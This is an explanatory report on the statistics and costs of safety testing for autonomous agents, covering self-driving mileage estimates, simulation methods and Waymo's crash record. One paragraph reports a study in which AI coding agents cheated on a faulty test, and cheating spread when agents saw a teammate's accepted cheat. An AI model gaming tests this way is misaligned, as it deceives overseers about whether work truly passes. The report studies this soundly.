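# How many real-world trials autonomous agents need before safe deployment, and who pays for them

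## Why rare harms take so many trials to measure

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person deciding each step. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, household robots and software agents that write and run code. These systems sometimes hurt people or destroy property, and someone has to find out how often before they are widely used. Simulation, laboratory tests and design inspections help, but only trials in conditions close to ordinary use reliably show how often harm occurs there. When the harm is rare, measuring it takes a great many trials. Each trial takes time and costs money, and a few injure someone.

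A *trial* is one unit of use in which harm could occur and someone could observe it, such as a mile of driving, a flight hour, a patient who receives a vaccine, or a task that a robot or software agent carries out. *Exposure* is the total number of trials under stated conditions. The failure rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. It means little without a *benchmark* to compare it with, such as the rate at which human drivers crash on the same roads. The *power* of a test is the probability that it will show a system to be safe enough when that is true. *External harm* is harm to people who neither sell nor use the system, such as a pedestrian whom a robotaxi hits, and whose loss the developer does not automatically bear.

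### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of ending in harm, and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. A single trial then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants confidence C that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials to make a clean record improbable for any system as bad as p, with a chance of no more than 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the length of a failure-free demonstration:

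n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The formula is standard in reliability engineering. Kalra and Paddock used it in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed to show that the failure rate is below p is about n = 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. This gives the rule of three, which states that after n trials with no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations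 has shown only that the death rate is below about 3%.

For a benchmark of one harm in 1,000 trials, the formula gives 2,995 clean trials, or about 3,000. Running only 1,000 would be too few, because a system that causes harm once in 1,000 trials on average still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without causing harm. That chance falls to 14% over 2,000 trials and 5% over 3,000. Each tenfold reduction in the benchmark rate requires about ten times as many trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and arrives at 299 clean trials for a rate of 1 in 100, and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000.

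The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing so clean a record, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It is not the probability that the system is safe. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian approach, which also takes into account how probable safety seemed beforehand. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior belief, so Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a limited belief and the method assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it.

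Prior confidence can lower or raise the number of trials needed. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, perhaps because a simple, well-verified emergency stop backs up the main software. By the paper's formula, that assessor needs only about 830 failure-free trials to reach 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 5,700.

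### When a failure occurs, and when a good system fails the test

Real systems do fail during tests, so a tester can decide in advance how many failures to allow. For the benchmark of 1 in 1,000, the number of trials needed is 1,000 times a multiplier that rises with the number of failures allowed. At 95% confidence, the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives multipliers of 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two. Allowing one failure therefore raises the test from 3,000 trials to about 4,740. The table below also shows what each plan means for a system that deserves to pass.

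| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% | over 99% |

All four plans give a system that sits exactly at 1 in 1,000 a 5% chance of passing, so they protect the public equally well at that point, but they differ in power, the chance that a safer system passes. The failure-free demonstration needs the fewest trials, but a system twice as safe as the benchmark fails it nearly four times out of five. NIST calls the shorter tests less "fair" to the supplier for this reason. Failing a safer system can also harm the public. Kalra and Paddock point out that wrongly holding back a car that drives better than people do would prolong the risks that human drivers pose.

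Testers have to decide how many failures to allow before the test begins. A tester who plans for 3,000 clean trials, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4,740 has given the system two ways to pass. For a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Small improvements take the most trials to demonstrate. If a system's true rate of harm is only 20% below the benchmark of 1 in 1,000, showing the difference with 95% confidence and 80% power takes about 124,000 trials, according to the formula Kalra and Paddock use for such comparisons.

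### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These numbers hold if the trials are independent, the system stays the same throughout, and the test conditions resemble real use. None of these assumptions is safe for an autonomous agent.

Trials are not independent when failures come in clusters. A car that misreads a faded lane marking will probably misread it every morning, and a thousand cars with the same software will all misread it. Kaur applies a standard correction, in which n trials in groups of m similar cases carry roughly the information of n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 trials carry the information of about 880 independent ones, and a record with no failures supports a bound on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 1,000. Kaur also counts a hundred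 probes of an AI model as one trial if an expert adapts each probe to the last reply.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analyze the extreme case where the first outcome determines all the others. The probability of a clean record is then 1 − p whatever its length, so 3,000 clean trials are no stronger evidence than one. Merely suspecting that outcomes cluster can also stop further trials from adding confidence. In the nuclear reactor example of *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), once the assessor's doubt about independence is as large as the doubt about the system itself, further clean tests do not raise worst-case confidence.

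Software agents that read each other's work provide a recent case. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI coding agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by using a forbidden trick. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Not every model was susceptible; Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A thousand solo runs would have shown little about how often agents cheat in teams, and a thousand runs inside one team would count for far fewer than a thousand independent trials because the agents influence each other.

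The assumption of an unchanged system is awkward because developers update their products all the time, often because a trial went badly. An update may remove a fault or introduce one, and earlier trials can't show which happened. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it can be more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume the fix changed nothing, than to discard the record and start again from zero, even though starting again looks stricter.

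Restarting the trials after a failure is more lenient than counting the failure if the system fails early. By the multipliers above, a system that fails at trial 100 needs 3,000 more clean trials if it starts afresh, but 4,640 if the failure is counted. If it fails at trial 2,000, restarting is stricter, requiring 3,000 more clean trials instead of 2,740.

Kaur points out that without some argument linking test conditions to conditions of use, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Harm may be concentrated in situations that customers meet every day but the test rarely produced. A partial argument allows some of the test evidence to count, but often less than one might expect. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car with a clean record in winter that is about to drive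 in the same city in summer. Even though the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones in their example. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the same family of methods to show that old exposure counts in full only if one is certain that the new setting or version is no worse.

### Slow learners and uninformative tests

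Engineers use "sample efficiency" to mean how much one learns from each trial. The term covers both how quickly the system improves and how quickly people can judge it. A system that learns slowly needs more trials to become safe. Even if a system was safe all along, showing that takes more trials when the test is uninformative.

When harms are rare, autonomous systems are harder both to train and to evaluate. Liu and Feng (2022) describe the training problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Most driving is uneventful and teaches the software almost nothing about crashes. The useful data comes from a tiny share of moments, including near misses as well as collisions. If that share is one in a million then, under a simplifying assumption, an algorithm that trains on all the data works from estimates with at least a million times the variance of those it would get from the critical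 moments alone. Each improvement to the software makes these moments rarer, which makes both further training and evaluation harder.

The remedy on the judging side is a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones, which a harsh test does not necessarily do. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds no harmful behaviour is then about as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as 4,400 clean answers to a fixed list of prompts on which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 and an acceptable one half as often. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, finding no harmful behaviour provides less than a fifth as much evidence.

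Efficient learning can even make a system harder to evaluate efficiently. A system that improves after every few trials is, strictly speaking, a new system each time, so its past results come from versions that no longer exist.

### Who bears the cost

The burden of a trial falls immediately on whoever runs it, and sometimes on people nearby. A system that barely meets a benchmark of one harm per 1,000 trials will cause three harms, on average, in the 3,000 trials of its own safety test. The knowledge gained benefits a much wider group, including users and bystanders, whether or not they paid for the trials. Rivals may also benefit, because they can study a published record, copy the precautions that worked and enter a market where someone else has already reassured customers.

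This affects how much testing a developer will choose to do, an incentive problem that economists have also modelled. Kaur ties the amount of evidence needed to the cost of releasing an unsafe system relative to the cost of needless delay. Suppose a tester initially thinks a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is as likely as one of 1 in 2,000. If an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as a delay, the tester should want 9,204 trials without a failure; if it is ten times as costly, 4,602. If the ratio for society is 100, a developer that bears the whole cost of delay but only a tenth of the cost of harm faces a ratio of ten, and so would stop after half as many trials as society would want.

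Somebody pays for the trials, or for the harm that goes unmeasured without them. The candidates are:

- developers, who fund the trials and lose sales while they run;
- investors, who cover a developer's losses until the product earns money;
- customers, who pay through the price, or by serving as the test population in a beta test (a release to a limited group in order to learn about harms before a full release);
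- bystanders, who pay in injuries and damage that nobody compensates;
- insurers, who pay claims and recover the money through premiums;
- taxpayers, who fund regulators, public research and any compensation that the state provides.

Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers would share the liability. They did not list bystanders, who would also be on the road with the cars.

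## The 2016 calculation of test miles for self-driving cars

In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the US nonprofit institute RAND, used that rate as the benchmark for self-driving cars in their 2016 study. Google's 55 test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009 and had been in 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. An earlier comparison they cite suggested that Google's cars had fewer minor crashes than human drivers, but the cars had driven too few miles to compare injuries or deaths, so Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough.

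### Three calculations

The first calculation gives the distance that cars must drive without a failure to demonstrate their safety, which is 275 million miles at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has since logged 271 million driverless miles. The required distance falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%.

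Since real cars will sometimes kill people, Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it takes to estimate the death rate to within 20%. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its own square root. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√x, which as a share of the count is 1.96/√x. For a margin of δ, the test therefore has to run until x = (1.96/δ)² deaths have occurred, and the miles needed at a death rate of λ are:

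n = (1.96/δ)² / λ

With δ at 0.2, that means 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

The last calculation is for a car that really is safer than human drivers and a tester who wants to prove it. Call the human rate λ₀ and the car's true rate λ₁. The miles needed are:

n = λ₁ × [(a + b) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here a is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and b depends on the power of the test. If the car's death rate is 20% below the human rate and b is zero, the formula gives 5 billion miles. Setting b to zero means 50% power, so a developer who drove 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of showing that the car was safer. For 80% power, b is 0.842 and the distance rises to 11 billion miles.

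Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so testers can measure them with far fewer miles. The years in brackets are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
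| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, at 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving looked practical only for comparing crash rates, and that even this might take years. Crashes are also an imperfect proxy for deaths, because a self-driving car could have fewer crashes than human drivers but more fatal ones.

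### Why small improvements are so expensive to prove

If the car is safer than human drivers by a fraction A, the last formula becomes:

n = [(1 − A) / A²] × (a + b)² / λ₀

The miles needed rise steeply as the gap between the car and human drivers narrows, because A is squared in the denominator. Random error in the measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the miles driven, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times the miles. As the gap approaches zero, the miles needed approach infinity. The table shows the effect for deaths, at 95% confidence and 80% power. The first row uses exact probabilities because Kalra and Paddock's approximation is accurate only with more than about 30 deaths.

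| True improvement over human drivers | Miles needed | Years for 100 cars | Deaths to expect during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 81 | 10 |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 518 | 99 |
| 10% | 51 billion | 2,300 | 500 |
| 5% | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 | 2,200 |

The test adds those 99 deaths if the cars drive empty to collect data. If the cars instead carry people on trips they would have made anyway, the test prevents about 25 deaths, because human drivers would kill about 124 people over the same 11.3 billion miles.

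A weaker claim would take fewer miles to prove. Kalra and Paddock mention a "non-inferiority" test, which shows only that the car is not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. With a margin of 10%, a car that is actually 20% safer would need about 5 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion.

They nevertheless regard all these figures as optimistic, because the formulas treat the human death rate as known and fixed. A single year's deaths give only an estimate of that rate, and the rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better designed. Injuries and crashes are also underreported, and adjusting for this using one study they cite would raise the human rates to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate means comparing two estimates, which takes more miles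 than comparing one estimate with a fixed number.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written books on the safety of self-driving cars, adds two problems that more miles cannot fix. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that companies have an incentive to choose a benchmark that makes their cars look good. For example, they might compare their own driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones. A good average can also hide a transfer of risk, such as from passengers to pedestrians.

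Another objection is that nobody holds human drivers to such a standard. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post replying to the RAND study, notes that we could not possibly test people this way. RAND's researchers accept the comparison up to a point, observing in testimony that passing a road test does not prove that someone will drive safely, yet the authorities accept it as enough for a licence. But examiners have generations of experience with people who passed, and a fault in self-driving software is present in every car that runs it, whereas a bad driver affects only one car.

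### What the miles would cost

Developers rarely publish what a test mile costs them. The blog post gives the price of an Uber ride as $2 a mile, which is a rough stand-in because a fare also has to cover a car and a driver. A real test mile probably costs more, since someone also has to pay for the sensors, the engineers and the analysis of the data. At $2 a mile:

- 275 million miles without a death cost $550 million;
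- 8.8 billion miles, to estimate the death rate to within 20%, cost $17.6 billion;
- 11.3 billion miles, to show a 20% improvement in deaths, cost $22.7 billion;
- 65 million miles, to show a 20% improvement in reported crashes, cost $130 million.

A large company could afford the crash comparison, but even the cheapest demonstration for deaths would be hard to justify if each software update required a new one. The expense is easier to justify for the country as a whole. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that US crashes impose economic and social costs of more than $800 billion a year, and $22.7 billion is less than 3% of that. However, no single developer would receive most of the benefit.

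Passengers can also pay for the miles. Each paid robotaxi trip adds to the miles driven and brings in money, while private testing only costs money. This gives developers a reason to open to the public early and gather the evidence afterwards, which exposes customers and other road users to the risk in the meantime.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying the release of self-driving cars can also lead to deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that releasing cars slightly less safe than human drivers might save lives overall, if developers used the experience to improve them quickly. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, another RAND researcher, modelled how waiting would affect road deaths. They compared allowing cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

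RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and account for 80% of miles within 30 years. These save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer. The researchers modeled 500 futures in all. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in every one. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports the gain as thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

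This result has two causes. Developers use experience from the road to improve the cars, and people replace their cars slowly, so an early start brings forward the date when most driving is automated. Slow replacement seems to matter more in the two scenarios above. The early cars become nearly perfect in 2035, only five years before the late ones go on sale, but by 2040 they have had 20 years to spread.

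The argument is partly convincing because few people buy a new kind of car at first. Suppose that cars 10% safer than human drivers drive 5% of US miles. They would prevent roughly 185 of the about 37,000 road deaths a year. If the developer is wrong and the cars are 10% more dangerous, they would add roughly 185 deaths. If the expected later reduction in deaths happens, it will be much larger than either number.

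That proviso is the weakest part of the case. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a tool for exploring assumptions about how fast the cars improve and spread, not for predicting either. If the cars stopped improving after release, or improved just as quickly in private testing, the benefit of early release would be much smaller. The start date proved too early, since nobody could buy a fully self-driving car in 2020.

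The policy also requires someone to know when a car is 10% safer than people. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, demonstrating this for deaths would take 51 billion miles. A car that was 90% safer would have a 92% chance of passing a 435-million-mile test of whether it was safer than human drivers, with one death allowed. Waiting for a better car therefore cuts the test miles needed by a factor of more than 100, even if people die because of the wait. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

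Kalra also warned that a backlash against one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. An outside injury researcher quoted by Medical Xpress (2017) also said the decision would depend partly on how well people tolerate machine error compared with human error.

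RAND had also observed in 2016 that a rule requiring cars to be at least as safe as people might give makers an incentive to build them only that safe. The people who gain from early release are not always those who bear its risks; a pedestrian killed by an immature car in its first year does not benefit from lives saved decades later. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that neither the spouse nor the companies had influenced the work.

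### Getting by with fewer miles

If driving enough test miles takes too long, engineers can try to learn more from each mile or replace some of them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways of doing so. Continental, a car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests, funded the work. The researchers still found that no method could fully replace road testing, and that each had gaps or other substantial shortcomings.

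Near misses are an obvious substitute for crashes in safety measurement because they happen far more often. An analyst might record the shortest time to collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the lowest values, and extend it to the point where the cars touch. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies of ordinary driving in which this method gave crash estimates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a standard test. The results were sensitive to the measure chosen. The method also depends on crashes lying at the far end of the same distribution as near misses, which may not be true for software. A car that cannot detect a certain kind of obstacle might hit one without a series of close calls beforehand.

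Engineers can also measure an event that sometimes leads to harm, instead of the harm itself. Suppose an emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, and one such event in 50 leads to a rear-end collision. The acceptable rate of needless braking is then 50 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the test can be one-fiftieth as long. This works only if the one-in-50 figure is right and still applies to the new car. It might not, since a car that brakes harder or in denser traffic would cause more collisions per event.

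Simulation replaces road miles with computing time. In the simplest form, engineers replay old sensor recordings through new software. This assumes that traffic has not changed since the recordings were made and that they match what the new car would sense, which is doubtful once someone changes or moves a camera. In a more ambitious approach, engineers list the situations a car might meet, estimate how often each occurs, simulate the car's response and add up the expected harm. This works only if the list is complete and the car's behaviour does not change abruptly between tested versions of a situation. Betschinske and colleagues doubt that any list could be complete, and cite evidence that behaviour does sometimes change abruptly.

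Accelerated testing concentrates the simulation on dangerous moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated vehicles around the car being tested to behave dangerously at selected moments and normally otherwise. The researchers discarded the uneventful moments from the training data. In one training exercise, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the software controlling the vehicles learned to cause crashes, which it failed to do when trained on all the data.

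A crash rate measured in such hostile traffic would be far too high, so the researchers corrected it with importance sampling. This method weights each crash by the probability of its sequence of events in normal traffic divided by the probability of that sequence in the test. If a sequence is 1,000 times more common in the test than on the road, a crash from it counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The weighted average equals the crash rate in normal traffic, provided that the test can produce every kind of crash that occurs there.

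Estimating a simulated car's crash rate on a two-lane highway to within 30% took about 190 million runs of 400 metres in normal traffic, enough for about 30 crashes. The accelerated test needed an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer, which cut the simulated distance from roughly 47 million miles to 23,000. Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the hostile traffic, but the reduction in runs was smaller because each weighted crash carried less information. Across their experiments, the researchers report tests between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. The corrected estimate is unbiased only with respect to the simulated version of normal traffic, so it will be wrong if that version misrepresents how people drive.

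### The October 2026 assessment

Several of the same researchers have since developed this approach into a safety assessment that an outside body could carry out without seeing a car's software. The assessment combines two tests (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam. The car faces a set of situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, at several levels of difficulty, and passes a situation only if it avoids a collision in every version. The researchers assume that a car that passes one version will very probably pass similar ones, though they apply this assumption to a narrower range of versions as difficulty increases. They leave out versions they class as trivial, where the car has to do little or nothing, so a car that did something dangerous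 in an easy situation could go undetected. This omission matters because, according to a finding the researchers cite, more than 90% of self-driving car crashes happen with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car makes whole trips through simulated traffic, and the researchers use importance sampling to estimate its crash rate. At each critical moment, the software selects the vehicle that poses the greatest danger and makes its risky manoeuvres more likely. The software estimates danger from how a human-like driver would fare in the car's place. If the tested car fails in situations that a person would handle easily, the test does much less to speed up the discovery of those failures.

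Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They first checked the simulated traffic against Michigan crash records. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 situations in the competency test. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs in which they crossed elsewhere. In about 3,500 simulated laps, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers, its estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation also showed that the car could freeze at a small roundabout if another vehicle edged in at a specific position relative to it. Autoware's developers then fixed this fault.

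Finding faults like this before a car reaches the public is valuable, but the trial was an easy test of measurement. A few thousand miles of ordinary, unaccelerated simulated driving would be enough to expose a system that crashes every 330 miles. It is harder to distinguish a car that is 20% safer than human drivers from one that is no safer. More runs reduce the random error in the estimate but not the errors in the simulated traffic, which could easily exceed 20% for a car that people respond to differently. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them, so the estimate leaves out every crash that begins with a detection failure. Liu and colleagues name the gap between simulation and reality as one of the main problems still to solve.

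They also ran a few physical tests at a closed track in Michigan. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases, which involved a turning car and a child-sized dummy. The tests were meant to show that the method works on a commercial vehicle, and ten cases can establish little more. Even if they had been a random sample of such encounters, ten passes would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than about 26% of them.

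## Waymo's record after 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about 1% short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's failure-free test for deaths requires. Waymo publishes this mileage online and compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. The June figures, still the latest in late November, are strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but they do not yet establish whether the cars also kill fewer people.

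### What each stage could show

Waymo passed one million driverless miles in January 2023. Its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* lists no injuries, 18 minor contacts, and two collisions of the kind that police record and that require a tow. A million miles was too few to show a reduction in injuries or deaths, though the company called the record further evidence that its system was reducing both. Most of the miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers have about two injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's current benchmark. At that rate, human drivers would have had a 14% chance of driving a million miles without an injury crash. They would have had a 99% chance of driving that far without a death.

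| Data through | Driverless miles | What the miles could show at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 million | No difference from human drivers |
| Late 2023 | 7.1 million | Fewer crashes overall |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million | Fewer serious injuries, but only if there had been none |
| December 2024 | 50 million | Fewer serious injuries |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | Fewer injury crashes in Atlanta considered alone |
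| June 2026 | 271.3 million | Still no firm conclusion about deaths |

The mileages for 2023 and mid-2024 come from The Verge Today's *Waymo safety hub miles crashes robotaxi transparency*. There was enough data to support the claim about serious injuries at some point during 2024. By the end of that year, human drivers covering as many miles in each city as Waymo had would have had about ten crashes in total with a serious injury or death. Waymo's published percentages imply only about three in its whole history, and human drivers would have had roughly a 1% chance of three or fewer by the end of 2024.

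Waymo's mileage has since grown much faster. The total was 127 million miles in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and it more than doubled in the next nine months. Waymo drove about as far in the second quarter of 2026 as in all the years through 2024. Growth like this makes raw crash counts misleading. Crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell, according to Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026).

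A national total can also obscure how little evidence there is from a new city. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the cars had no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2. Human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none over that distance. The cars also had statistically significantly fewer of the less serious injury crashes, which are common enough to measure over a few million miles.

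### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that developers must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It counts crashes in which something touched one of its cars in traffic, whoever was at fault, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved. It leaves out cars that were properly parked, because police statistics do not count them as crashed vehicles.

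The human benchmark comes from police records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. If it drove 70% of its miles in a district with five human crashes per million miles and 30% in one with two, the benchmark would be 4.1 crashes per million miles.

People also fail to report many crashes. Based on a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, Waymo raises the police-recorded rate of these crashes by 47%. It does not adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

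Waymo's crash rate and the human rate are comparable only if they use the same unit. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles. The average police-recorded crash in the US involves 1.8 vehicles, so human drivers' 1.9 crashes per million miles amount to 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's count with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

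| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The ranges in the table account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts (about 183, 80 and 3, calculated from the published percentages) but not for error in the benchmark. Waymo says chance variation in the human figures hardly matters because people drive so many more miles. A systematic error in the benchmark would matter more, but it would have to be very large to reverse the result. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance. Even if the true number were half that, it would be 29, compared with Waymo's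 three.

The evidence that Waymo reduces injury crashes is stronger than the evidence for how large the reduction is. In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is an estimate of the injury crashes avoided, counting one person per crash. Without its correction for unreported crashes, the estimate falls to about 510 crashes and the reduction falls to 74%.

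The largest share of the reduction, about 46%, comes from intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes compared with about 404 expected. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

### The insurance institute's count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), left out the automated-car crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. US car insurers fund the IIHS.

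The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which contained 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents on private property, incidents involving cars under manual control, and events that were not crashes, such as running over small debris. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

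| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a 67% reduction, so the mix of cities does not explain the difference.

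The apparent lack of any advantage in Austin is based on only two Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, so the result is consistent with a true Waymo crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own comparison shows 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

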